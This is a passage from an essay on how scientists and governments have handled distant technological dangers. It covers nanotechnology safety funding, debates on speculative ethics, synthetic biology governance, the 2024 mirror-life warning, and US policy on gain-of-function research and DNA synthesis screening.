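Safety's share of spending jumped in 2013 mainly because total spending fell by $307 million, while safety spending rose by only $5 million. The total fell mostly because the Defense Department reported much less nanotechnology research. The two categories in the table differ, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of the later decline.

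Some campaigners thought even the higher sums were too low, and at least one group called for a moratorium on nanotechnology research. Spending on social and ethical questions is harder to track because agencies reported it together with education. The combined total was $39 million in 2007 and $42 million in 2012. Agencies then moved this spending into the much larger category of foundational research.

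Focusing on a measurable hazard did not make funding for safety research secure. For 2026, the president asked Congress to cut the whole initiative by about a third and its spending on responsible development by about two thirds. The request included no nanotechnology funding for NIOSH, which had recommended the limits on nanotubes.

### Nordmann's case against speculative ethics

Philosophers also took up nanotechnology, and many of them wrote about its more distant possibilities. Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt in Germany, argued in *If and Then* (2007) that they should mostly stop. He objected to arguments that begin with something merely possible and end with a demand for action now. One of his examples came from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small group that still worked on Drexler's ideas. The group argued that if molecular manufacturing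 was achievable within 20 to 50 years, we needed to prepare for an age of global abundance, a conclusion that no longer treats the technology as hypothetical.

Nordmann objected that this argument makes a remote possibility look like a forecast, often by confusing what physical law permits with what engineers can build. He also objected that it uses up ethical concern, "a scarce resource" that philosophers should not waste on incredible futures. While philosophers debated machines that might one day read minds, surgeons were already implanting electrodes that could change a patient's mood, and few ethicists had noticed.

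He thought visions of molecular manufacturing could help a society reflect on itself, provided nobody mistook them for foresight. He also accepted warnings about global warming, because they started from evidence of a trend already under way.

In *Mind the gap revisited* (2009), Nordmann and Rip applied the argument to all of nanoethics, which by then had its own journal and more than 100 papers and reports. They noticed that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical debate, because the debate made their promises more credible. They recommended "reality checks" on both promises and concerns.

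Nordmann and Rip doubted the promised benefits as much as the dangers, as one would expect of an honest technical objection, so it is unlikely that they were simply defending the field. But they also worried that futuristic fears could "cast a shadow on all ongoing work", which is a concern about the field's reputation. The argument was clearly useful to Richard Jones, a critic of Drexler. *Against nanoethics*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, illustrates it with molecular nanotechnology.

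### Replies to Nordmann

Defenders of speculation answered that an unlikely danger can deserve attention if it is bad enough. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a billion lives is, on average, as bad as the certain loss of a million. Nordmann and Rip replied that studying such a danger takes time away from others. That is true, but it only affects how much attention the danger should get. If 90 of 100 ethicists are studying mind reading, most of them should probably do something else, but it doesn't follow that nobody should study it.

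It is hard to tell which futures are not credible without examining them. Nordmann suggested examining the visions used to justify currently funded research. Under this rule, when a field refuses to fund a technology, ethicists also stop examining it. They would have stopped examining molecular manufacturing in 2003, although a private company has since begun to build with single molecules.

Two of Nordmann's examples now look weaker than when he wrote. In one, he mocked the minutes of a workshop whose participants thought that paralysed people might communicate through a brain implant at nearly the speed of speech by 2020. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that produced 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. Progress was slower than the participants had thought possible, but their forecast was not absurd. Nordmann was right on a finer point, since these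 devices detect attempts to move the speech muscles and do not read thoughts.

Nordmann's other example was Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2006 that anyone who ruled out human-level AI by 2050 was "making a big assumption". Nordmann took this as asking people to believe something just because nobody could disprove it. Bostrom concluded only that the possibility was worth considering, and few AI researchers would disagree in 2026.

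Other philosophers defended speculation. Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, argued that it lets people raise questions "that might otherwise go unvoiced". As a compromise, Armin Grunwald proposed that philosophers keep exploring distant possibilities but not present the results as applied ethics. This would address the complaint about false forecasts, but the philosophers might lose their funding, because agencies tend to pay for ethics that they can apply. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, warn that judging all bioethics by its practical impact may wrongly restrict speculative work.

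Another weakness of nanoethics was that it had few problems of its own. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* points out that bioethicists, when they began in the 1960s, had long-standing medical problems to work on. Ethicists of nanotechnology had to borrow problems from toxicologists or imagine new ones.

### The 2006 dispute over synthetic biology

Synthetic biologists met at Berkeley in May 2006 for their second international conference, where they planned to vote on rules for their own field. The proposals mainly concerned misuse. Companies that make DNA to order would check each order for the genes of dangerous microbes, and researchers would refuse to buy from companies that did not. Anyone with doubts about an experiment could ask for confidential advice.

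Just before the meeting, a coalition of more than 30 civil society groups, including the technology watchdog ETC Group, published an open letter asking the scientists to withdraw the plan. The groups objected that researchers were about to regulate themselves without consulting anyone else. They also thought the agenda was too narrow because it left out effects on the environment, health and livelihoods. The scientists published a declaration for comment instead of holding the vote.

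The organisers at Asilomar in 1975 excluded weapons from the agenda and kept laboratory accidents, while biologists in 2006 put weapons first and left out most other issues. Both agendas consisted of problems biologists could do something about themselves, by weakening bacteria in 1975 and checking DNA orders in 2006. Such measures could not settle who should own the technology or how it would affect farmers.

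The scientists' narrower approach produced results. In 2009 several of the largest DNA suppliers formed a consortium to screen orders, and the US government published voluntary guidance on screening the next year. A broader debate would have been fairer, but it would probably have taken much longer to produce any rule.

### Human practices at SynBERC

NSF tried to bring social questions into the laboratory. In 2006 it funded the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC), led from Berkeley by the chemical engineer Jay Keasling, on condition that the centre include an "ethics" component. Rabinow and Bennett (2009) recall that Keasling and his colleagues were willing to include one, but that neither they nor NSF had a clear idea what it would do.

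Paul Rabinow, a Berkeley anthropologist, and Gaymon Bennett took on the job. The usual model was the programme on ethical, legal and social implications that the Human Genome Project had funded since 1990, in which scholars studied the consequences of research that scientists had planned without them. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Synthetic Collaborations and Experimental Human Science*, NSF asked the two men to design a new approach, which they called "human practices". They would work beside the biologists and help shape the research as it developed, instead of assessing its consequences afterwards. Balmer and Bulpin (2013) place the experiment among several attempts around the world to bring natural and social scientists together.

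The experiment went badly. Rabinow and Bennett (2012) headed the chapter on 2009 in their account, *Designing human practices*, "from discordancy to indeterminacy". Anne Bundschuh, who reviewed the book, writes that the centre expected the social scientists to understand the biology but did not expect the biologists to learn anything in return. Rabinow and Bennett concluded that collaboration between such unequal partners would almost certainly fail without fundamental changes. By 2011 the bioengineer Drew Endy had replaced Rabinow as leader of the programme.

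The engineers also had grounds for complaint. They wanted practical help with safety and security, but Rabinow offered them a philosophical inquiry. In the *Human Practices* slides for the National Academies, he gave one word, "flourishing", as the programme's measure of success. Engineers can test whether a genetic circuit works, but nobody could have measured when or how much SynBERC had made anyone flourish.

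Rabinow was describing his own failure, so he had reason to blame the centre's structure. His explanation is still convincing because the terms of the grant support it. NSF required the centre to have an ethics programme, and it had one from the day it opened, but nothing obliged Keasling's team to change an experiment in response to the programme's findings.

### The 2010 presidential commission

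In May 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute announced that its researchers had made a bacterium's entire genome from synthesised DNA and used it to take over a living cell. President Obama asked his bioethics commission to report on synthetic biology within six months.

The commission recommended "prudent vigilance", rejecting both a ban until scientists had identified every risk and a policy of leaving them alone. It saw no need for a moratorium or new laws at that stage. Officials would assess risks repeatedly as the technology advanced, and before anyone released a synthetic organism outdoors. The White House would coordinate the agencies and report on their progress. The commission also wanted ethics training for engineers, who often had none, and an independent organisation to check exaggerated claims about the field. It advised people to avoid phrases such as "playing God".

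More than 50 environmental and other groups protested that the commission had relied too much on scientists' self-control and on "suicide genes", which are meant to kill an organism that escapes. Their objection to the genes was reasonable, since bacteria can lose them by mutation. But the commission treated its own judgement as temporary and gave the White House the task of reviewing it, which the nanotechnology programme never did.

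### Who keeps the original question

Substitution works best when the nearer problem calls for similar skills or institutions to the distant one. A company that learns to screen DNA orders for smallpox has staff, software and customer records that it could later use to guard against a microbe nobody has yet designed. Toxicologists who had studied asbestos and soot were well prepared to study nanotubes, but their knowledge of lungs would be little help in judging whether a factory could copy itself in three hours or what an army might do with it.

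If the skills do not carry over, somebody has to keep watching the distant problem, even if it takes only a few weeks every few years. In the 2003 Act, the U.S. Congress made the study of self-replicating machines a "one-time" part of the programme's first three-yearly review. The reviews have continued, and the latest, in 2025, dealt with the programme's instruments, staff and buildings, and recommended a census of them and a map.

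## Mirror life: a distant danger raised by the field itself

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked their colleagues never to create mirror life, which nobody yet knew how to make. Some of the 38 had hoped to make it themselves. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) wrote that they could not rule out lethal infections "in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans". The danger was as theoretical as that of runaway assemblers had been, but within about a year funders, national academies and United Nations bodies had taken up the issue.

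### How a mirror bacterium could cause harm

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, a property called chirality. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed units and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would reverse every such molecule. Evolution could not produce one, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all of them at once.

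On its own, a mirror bacterium would work as well as the ordinary strain it was copied from. The danger lies in how other living things would respond to it. Immune systems detect bacteria with sensors that fit ordinary molecules, the way a left glove fits only a left hand. To make antibodies, the body usually has to cut foreign proteins into pieces, and experiments show that mirror proteins resist cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria constantly slip through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy animal clears them. If the animal failed to detect mirror bacteria, they could keep multiplying until they killed it.

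K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, lacked several properties needed to cause an epidemic. Adamala and colleagues argue that a mirror bacterium might need no special adaptation to its host, because the host's defences would hardly work against it. For the same reason, it might infect a very wide range of species.

Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. It would mainly struggle to find food, because it could not use many of the sugars and amino acids that other cells live on. It would depend on nutrients that have no handedness, such as carbon dioxide if it made its own food, or fatty acids and some fermentation products if it did not. Ordinary *E. coli* can grow well on nutrients of this kind.

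A mirror bacterium that grew more slowly than ordinary bacteria could still spread if few enough of its cells died. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ordinary bacteria in a pond grow by 50% a day and lose as many to viruses and predators, so their numbers stay level. A mirror bacterium that grew by only 5% a day and lost 1% would double about every 18 days. If the current also washed away 6% of the mirror bacteria each day, they would die out.

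Richard Jones's argument against "gray goo" was that an engineered replicator could not compete with evolved organisms. That argument is also weaker against mirror life, because a mirror bacterium would be a mirror image of an evolved organism, and its natural enemies would have adapted to the unmirrored version.

The scientists rejected containment, the remedy that biologists had chosen at Asilomar in 1975. A laboratory could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient not found in nature, but evolution or human error could undo the safeguard, and somebody else could later make a version without it. Mirror antibiotics might protect some patients, but nobody could treat every wild plant and animal.

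### What is still missing

Chemists can already make large mirror proteins and strands of mirror DNA more than a thousand units long. The New York Times (2024) reported that in 2022 Yuan Xu and Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China made mirror enzymes that copy mirror genes into RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the ribosome. Nobody has made a mirror ribosome, which would build mirror proteins from those instructions, or assembled even an ordinary living cell entirely from non-living parts.

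Adamala and colleagues thought mirror life was at least a decade away. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives an estimate of 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. In November 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, still used the 10-to-30-year range.

### From an ignored letter to a 299-page report

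The idea that mirror life might be dangerous was more than thirty years old. In *Opening remarks* to a workshop, Smith (2025) quoted a 1992 letter in *Science* warning that mirror life "would have built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life". The letter urged anyone hoping to synthesise life to consider the matter "in detail before getting started".

Funders later paid for early work anyway. *Danger in the mirror*, an article in The Biologist (Ireland, 2026), reports that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a group that wanted to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells. Chinese and European agencies supported related projects. Experts also doubted the danger. When the geneticist George Church, who later signed the 2024 warning, was asked about mirror pathogens in 2010, he at first replied that they could not infect us, according to *Biological risk from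 the mirror world*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

The new study began with Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT who studies the risks of biotechnology. As mirror cells began to look possible, he took his concerns to Open Philanthropy. It brought researchers working on mirror cells, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, together with specialists in immunology, plants and evolution. The plant biologist Jonathan Jones told the New York Times that the discussion had felt like science fiction and that "it took me a while to take it seriously".

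The group then spent weeks searching the scientific literature for a reason the danger could not be real. "We've all done our best to shoot it down," said the evolutionary biologist Vaughn Cooper. "And we failed." Adamala and her colleagues gave up their work on mirror cells.

The signers worked in nine countries, including China and the United States. They included the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter and the genome scientist Craig Venter, and many belonged to national academies, according to a list shown at the National Academies in Washington. They released a 299-page technical report with the article so that other specialists could check each step. They also considered deliberate misuse.

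### Is the danger overstated?

Some scientists think mirror life is too remote to worry about. The blog post *Mirror Life* quotes the view that a mirror organism is "well beyond the reach of present-day science". Adamala and colleagues agreed that mirror life was distant, and argued that this left time to prevent it.

Doubts about the immune system are more serious. According to Ireland, computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, suggested that few existing antibiotics would work on a mirror bacterium, but the evidence that it would evade immune systems is less certain. Immune systems rely partly on chains of sugars to tell the body's own cells from foreign ones, and the handedness of these sugars already varies between species. In the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of a 2025 workshop, attendees also noted that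 some mirror-image amino acids occur in nature. Animals may therefore be better able to fight mirror bacteria than the warning implies.

Laboratories could test the immune response without making anything alive, by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience thinks this should be the next experiment. A strong response would undermine the prediction of untreatable infections, though mirror bacteria might still spread in soil and water. Adamala and colleagues called their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and asked for evidence against it, but wanted no one to build mirror life until that evidence existed.

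### Useful molecules and the mirror ribosome

Another objection is that a ban might restrict useful chemistry. Mirror proteins last longer in the body because natural enzymes cannot easily break them down, and chemists hope to use them in drugs for diseases from HIV to Alzheimer's. At a British roundtable in January 2025, summarised in the UK government's *Mirror life*, experts wanted rules to distinguish single mirror molecules from anything that could copy itself.

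The *Science* article had already made that distinction and proposed no new restrictions on research into mirror proteins and nucleic acids for other purposes. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) likewise describes mirror-image molecules as "not a focus of concern". Drug makers would lose little from a ban on mirror organisms, since chemists can make the molecules without them.

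The mirror ribosome is harder to classify, because it would make mirror proteins easier to manufacture but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. According to WHO, some scientists see it as a red line. Fady would prefer that nobody made one, but told Ireland he could accept its use outside cells if nobody then put it into an organism or a synthetic cell. Adamala and colleagues proposed narrow limits, covering the finished organism and some components, such as a complete mirror genome and a full set of mirror proteins. They also suggested monitoring sales of the building blocks of mirror DNA.

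### Could the publicity do harm?

A long public report on a catastrophic organism might interest someone who wanted a weapon. Publicity can also distort the debate. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a discussion at which Gérard Escher, an adviser to the Geneva science-policy foundation, raised the problem of public narratives running ahead of the science. He favoured a few narrow prohibitions over a sweeping framework. By then the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had cited mirror life as one reason for moving the Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, according to SBS's *'Existential threat'*.

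The main reply, given in RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, is that the materials and skills are available around the world, so secrecy would not work and would make rival countries suspicious of one another. RAND recommends that the United States work with China from the start. Without a public warning, scientists could also have used public grants to pursue mirror cells, unaware of the danger. But a warning cannot be withdrawn if the technology later becomes cheap, so the case for publicity depends partly on governments using the time the warning gives them.

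### The 2025 Asilomar meeting

Ten weeks after the warning, biologists returned to Asilomar for a meeting called "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". Drew Endy, one of the organisers, had signed the *Science* article. The programme covered biological weapons, which the first meeting had excluded fifty years earlier. It also covered artificial intelligence, synthetic cells and organisms designed for use outside the laboratory.

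The participants in 2025 drew up separate appeals, called entreaties, for individuals to sign, whereas those in 1975 had voted on a single statement. One entreaty, quoted by Ireland, was that nobody should create mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks.

This format made it easier to discuss weapons, because nobody had to settle a disagreement before putting a subject on the programme. But the result carried less authority. The 1975 statement had become NIH's interim rules, whereas the entreaties were not binding, and the meeting produced no agreed rules on weapons or mirror life.

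### Meetings, funders and governments

The signers continued their work through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which organises discussions of the risks. In June 2025 scientists met at the Institut Pasteur (*Paris Conference on Risks from Mirror Life*, 2025). The National Academies held their workshop in September. In October, biosafety officers and congressional staff joined scientists at a meeting in Washington (Vogel, *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'*).

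Ireland's article and GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter about catastrophic biological risks, report the main positions that followed:

| Organisation | Position | Kind of commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Several US funders | Will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life | Their own policy |
| UK Research and Innovation | Lists mirror biology as research with potential for misuse | Guidance |
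| UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | Precautionary global moratorium | Recommendation |
| UK government | Will work towards identifying and reducing the risks | Policy commitment |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative and China Arms Control and Disarmament Association | National and international frameworks; nobody should ever create mirror life | Joint statement |

None of these is a binding rule. Fady was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not at least declared a moratorium on work that leads directly to mirror life. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe found that many scientists and officials initially thought self-regulation might be enough. When she and her colleagues presented them with scenarios, such as political tension driving a country to seek a new weapon, many of them decided that existing controls were inadequate.

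The support is also less independent than the number of organisations suggests. According to the National Academies, the Dialogues Fund asked for their workshop. The fund also provides the secretariat for the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, which is drafting policy recommendations. Two of that group's four chairs signed the 2024 warning. Another signer, Matthew Nicotra, helped write RAND's guide for policymakers. Much of WHO's account of the danger closely follows the wording of the *Science* article. These bodies may all be right, but most of them relied on one analysis.

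### Why this warning was heard

The signers' standing made it hard for other biologists to treat them as outsiders, and those who gave up their own projects clearly had no wish to promote mirror cells. But their standing does not explain why they changed their minds, since Church was already eminent when he played down the danger in 2010. Months of analysis seem to have persuaded them, and the technical report then gave their colleagues specific claims to dispute.

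Few people had much to lose from warnings about mirror life. Ireland (2026) reports in the BBC Science Focus article *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that no research group is known to be trying to create a mirror organism. The National Science Foundation's $4 million grant was tiny compared with the federal budget for nanotechnology. A reader commenting on *Biological risk from the mirror world* contrasts mirror life with fossil fuels, nuclear weapons and AI, all of which some people have strong reasons to want.

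The signers also wrote that much research on ordinary synthetic cells should continue, although progress in that field could help make mirror cells possible. Several of them work on synthetic cells, and this distinction placed the danger outside most of their own research, which resembles what Thomas Gieryn called protection of autonomy. They also had a sound technical reason for the distinction, because an ordinary synthetic cell would lack the reversed molecules that make mirror life dangerous.

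Earlier warnings help to show which of these conditions mattered:

| Warning | Who gave it | Work at stake | Published analysis | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Leading molecular biologists | Experiments many laboratories were ready to do | A letter | A pause, then rules that NIH had mostly lifted by about 1982 |
| "Gray goo", 1986 | An engineer from outside chemistry | Later, a programme worth over $1 billion a year | A popular book; a technical one in 1992 | Prominent chemists rejected it |
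| Mirror life, 1992 | Scientists writing in *Science* | Very little | A letter | Funders later supported early work |
| Mirror life, 2024 | 38 scientists, some working towards mirror cells | A few projects | A 299-page report | Funders and academies took it up |

Researchers did not act on the 1992 warning, even though they had little to give up. In 1974, biologists paused some of the most promising experiments in their field, and they did so without a long technical report. In both 1974 and 2024, prominent researchers warned about work they had planned themselves, at a time when that work was possible or beginning to look possible. Four cases are too few to prove that this was decisive. The 2024 group also had a wealthy funder to bring its members together, which may have mattered as much as their reputations.

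How long restraint lasts may depend more on what scientists would have to give up. By 1977, when recombinant DNA had become valuable, Paul Berg and other biologists were campaigning against legislation to control it. Mirror-life researchers have not yet faced that pressure, because nobody can make money from mirror life. The mirror ribosome would be a better test, since biotechnology companies could use one. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* describes a summit planned for Singapore in September 2026 as the best near-term chance to build a consensus against creating mirror life.

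## What the exclusions did to later governance

When scientists leave a danger off their agenda, other people may take responsibility for it. The exclusion does lasting damage only if nobody else takes responsibility, or if they act later or less effectively than the scientists would have.

### Biological weapons after 1975

Governments had already agreed to ban biological weapons when the Asilomar organisers excluded the subject from their meeting in February 1975. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, took effect a month later. It forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile microbes and toxins for hostile use, "whatever their origin or method of production", so on a plain reading it covered recombinant DNA from the start. After the meeting, David Baltimore told his fellow organisers that it might be possible to get an official interpretation saying so. According to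 Cobb, this reading won support at a UN disarmament conference in 1976, and the convention's members adopted it at their first review conference, in Geneva in 1980. If the Asilomar participants had endorsed the Plasmid Working Group's request for a treaty, they would have been asking for a ban that governments had already signed.

The convention has never had a means of checking whether its members obey it. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Diplomats tried to add inspections in the 1990s but gave up in 2001. Imperiale and Casadevall attribute the lack of verification partly to the difficulty of recognising a biological weapons programme, since the same equipment can grow a vaccine or a weapon. They count 188 member states and no documented biological attack by one state on another in the treaty's first 50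 years, but a country can break the treaty without attacking anyone.

The Soviet Union did so on a large scale. FERMENT, its programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA, had started before Asilomar and, according to Cobb, succeeded. In April 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. American diplomats raised the outbreak in March 1980, during the review conference, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The delegates could agree that the treaty covered recombinant DNA but had no way to find out whether a member was breaking it. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

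Open discussion at Asilomar could not have prevented a secret programme that was already under way, and probably would not have exposed it either. In the 1980s Matthew Meselson, the weapons expert whose knowledge Cobb thinks the meeting needed, found it plausible that tainted meat had caused the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, as Soviet officials claimed. He helped to disprove that claim only after leading a team to the city in 1992.

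Biologists in democracies had more influence over their own governments. Cobb notes that American military interest in recombinant DNA was growing after Asilomar, and a resolution against military work on it might have led some scientists to refuse such work or campaign for inspections. A detailed discussion could also have given weapons makers ideas. But Baltimore had already mentioned the danger in front of journalists, so the organisers kept little secret by not discussing it further.

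Baltimore later doubted that the technique had made much difference to weapons. Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference* his view that natural microbes remain more promising as weapons than artificial ones. He also thought worry about recombinant weapons had probably distracted people from natural ones. Grace wrote the study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, which wanted to know whether early work on AI risk had successful precedents.

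### Human genetic engineering

Gene therapy, the other subject that Baltimore ruled out, eventually came before NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. NIH had created the committee in response to the same controversy, to prevent laboratory accidents. In the 1980s the committee began to review plans for gene therapy, several years before the first approved trial in 1990. It declined to consider changes that a patient's children would inherit.

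The gene-editing method CRISPR made those changes practical after 2012. In 2015 Baltimore chaired an international summit on human gene editing, whose organisers called it irresponsible to create edited babies before scientists had settled the safety questions and society had broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had created such babies, and Baltimore called this a failure of self-regulation by scientists. A longer discussion in 1975 would hardly have stopped He, who ignored the summit's much more recent and specific warning.

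### Gain-of-function research

For decades American rules treated accidents and misuse separately. NIH's guidelines covered how to keep organisms inside the laboratory, and the weapons convention applied to governments. Neither covered research that might help a terrorist. After somebody mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001, the US government began to fill this gap by tightening control of dangerous microbes and setting up an advisory board on biosecurity.

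Gain-of-function research raises both problems. The term covers experiments that give a microbe new or stronger abilities, often to learn how it might become more dangerous in nature. In 2011 it emerged that teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The biosecurity board feared misuse and asked journals to leave out the details, but changed its advice in 2012. Other scientists thought an escape was more likely than an attack. In 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the government paused funding for such work on influenza and two coronaviruses, then lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced case-by-case review. Officials had first tried to control what was published, and later turned to containment for much the same research.

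The dispute became more bitter after 2020, when some scientists and politicians suspected that covid-19 had come from a laboratory in Wuhan. A 2024 policy put research open to misuse and work on enhanced pandemic pathogens under one set of rules. According to CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, a stricter policy has replaced it. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It lists seven outcomes, such as making a microbe spread more easily or resist treatment, and bans work that has a substantial risk of producing one of them and could seriously harm society. An independent board must review work that might come close to meeting these criteria.

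The list is nearly the same as one the government had used since 2012 to identify research open to misuse. It also overlaps with the 1974 letter's request about antibiotic resistance. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms, which makes part of the 2024 warning about mirror life a condition of US research funding.

Earlier rules covered a limited list of known germs. Galen Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, an update for a federation of biological societies, explains that the new policy covers research according to its likely consequences. This suits speculative risks better, because a list of known germs cannot include an organism that nobody has made, but it leaves more to judgement. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology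 (ASM), which objected that the broad categories could halt research needed to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, wanted the government to invest in safe laboratories and training instead, which is close to what the Asilomar conference recommended in 1975.

In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of this research. But the policy applies only to federally funded work and mostly does not cover research done entirely on computers. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed instructions. In the meantime, President Trump's May 2025 suspension stays in place.

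Asilomar may be one reason accidents and misuse were long handled separately, since it gave biologists a method for containing organisms but none for deciding which results to withhold. The link is weak, though, because safety officers and police usually work apart in other industries too, and the attacks of 2001 and the pandemic shaped the later rules much more directly.

### Screening DNA orders

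Rules against misuse also developed slowly where scientists had a practical remedy. In 2002 researchers made poliovirus chemically, which showed that a person might be able to obtain a virus without a sample of it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private firms responded in the mid-2000s by developing software to check orders for synthetic DNA. The government's 2010 guidance was voluntary. In 2024 a White House framework made screening a condition of federal research money (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*), but the order of May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace it.

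The replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers, who must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) and keep records for at least eight years. The same applies to benchtop machines that make DNA, which must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

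As of December 2026, screening is a condition of federal funding. Companies and individuals who don't take that money are exempt, and so are suppliers who sell only to them. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in January by Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would have the Commerce Department write rules on the security of DNA synthesis. The House has a similar bill, and in mid-November NTI was still urging Congress to merge the two and pass the result early in its next term.

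Much of the industry wants a law requiring screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter signed by DNA manufacturers and by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Manufacturers who screen compete with others who save money by not screening, and a law would remove that disadvantage. Boston's biotechnology firms had likewise found local rules useful. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulator, but thinks foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep American customers.

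The new policy has several gaps. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a report for a Chinese science newspaper, relays the reactions of American experts. Kevin Esvelt, who began the work on mirror life, thinks a determined person could get around the length limit by splitting an order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy does not cover machines that laboratories already own, and Drew Endy is unsure that NIST will have the money to carry out its role.

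NIH issued its first guidelines on recombinant DNA 16 months after Asilomar, but more than 20 years passed between the synthesis of poliovirus and the first requirement to screen DNA orders. The biologists of 1975 had paused their own experiments and needed rules before they could resume, which gave everyone a reason to hurry. There was no such pressure to write screening rules, because DNA orders were never paused. The Asilomar organisers are not much to blame for the delay, because they could not have designed a system to check DNA orders when hardly anyone could order a gene by post.

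### Molecular manufacturing after 2006

No public body seems to have taken lasting responsibility for the long-range question about molecular manufacturing after the National Research Council's 2006 review. No agency was required to follow up on the experiments the Council recommended. When Open Philanthropy looked for people working on the subject in 2015, it found a few small non-profit organisations and little explicit interest in universities, although related fields, such as folding DNA into structures, were active. The US Department of Energy funded some work on atomically precise manufacturing, but to develop the technology rather than to study its dangers.

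The Council had identified part of the reason. It found Drexler's questions hard to evaluate because they lay "outside the mainstream of both conventional science" and conventional engineering. Scientists study what exists, and engineers mostly design things that can be built soon. Few in either group had a professional reason to work out what a factory might do if it could one day be built.

Keeping the House's wording in the 2003 Act would probably have changed little, since the Council examined molecular manufacturing anyway and nobody would have been required to fund the House's research agenda. But under that wording, if the Council had found the technology feasible, it would also have had to estimate a date, which later reviewers could have compared with events. Experts still disagreed in 2015, when Drexler and Chris Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that a dangerous form of the technology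 might be possible within a decade, given heavy investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three experts it consulted expected it later. The decade has passed without the heavy investment, so the forecast remains untested.

So far the lack of rules for nanofactories has done no visible harm, because nobody has built one. Even if officials had spent twenty years writing such rules, there would have been nothing to regulate. Open Philanthropy doubted that policy research would achieve much while people still disagreed about feasibility. It was also unsure whether faster progress would be good or bad, and a large official programme might have brought the danger closer.

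The people who stopped monitoring the technology, however, did not know that it would fail to arrive, and continuing would have been cheap. If a small panel had reviewed the evidence every five years at $500,000 per review, four reviews would have cost $2 million, less than a ten-thousandth of what the nanotechnology initiative spent over those twenty years. The panel would mostly have reported little change until a company in Ottawa began to place carbon atoms with a molecular tool.

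### Asilomar as a model

Scientists still admire Asilomar long after NIH relaxed the rules that came out of it. Imperiale and Casadevall call the guidelines and the research that followed "a remarkable success story". But Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that the meeting's real legacy is a style of self-regulation in which scientists take charge of the risks and expect public trust in return. He thinks this can protect their autonomy for a while but has ultimately "engendered reactive distrust".

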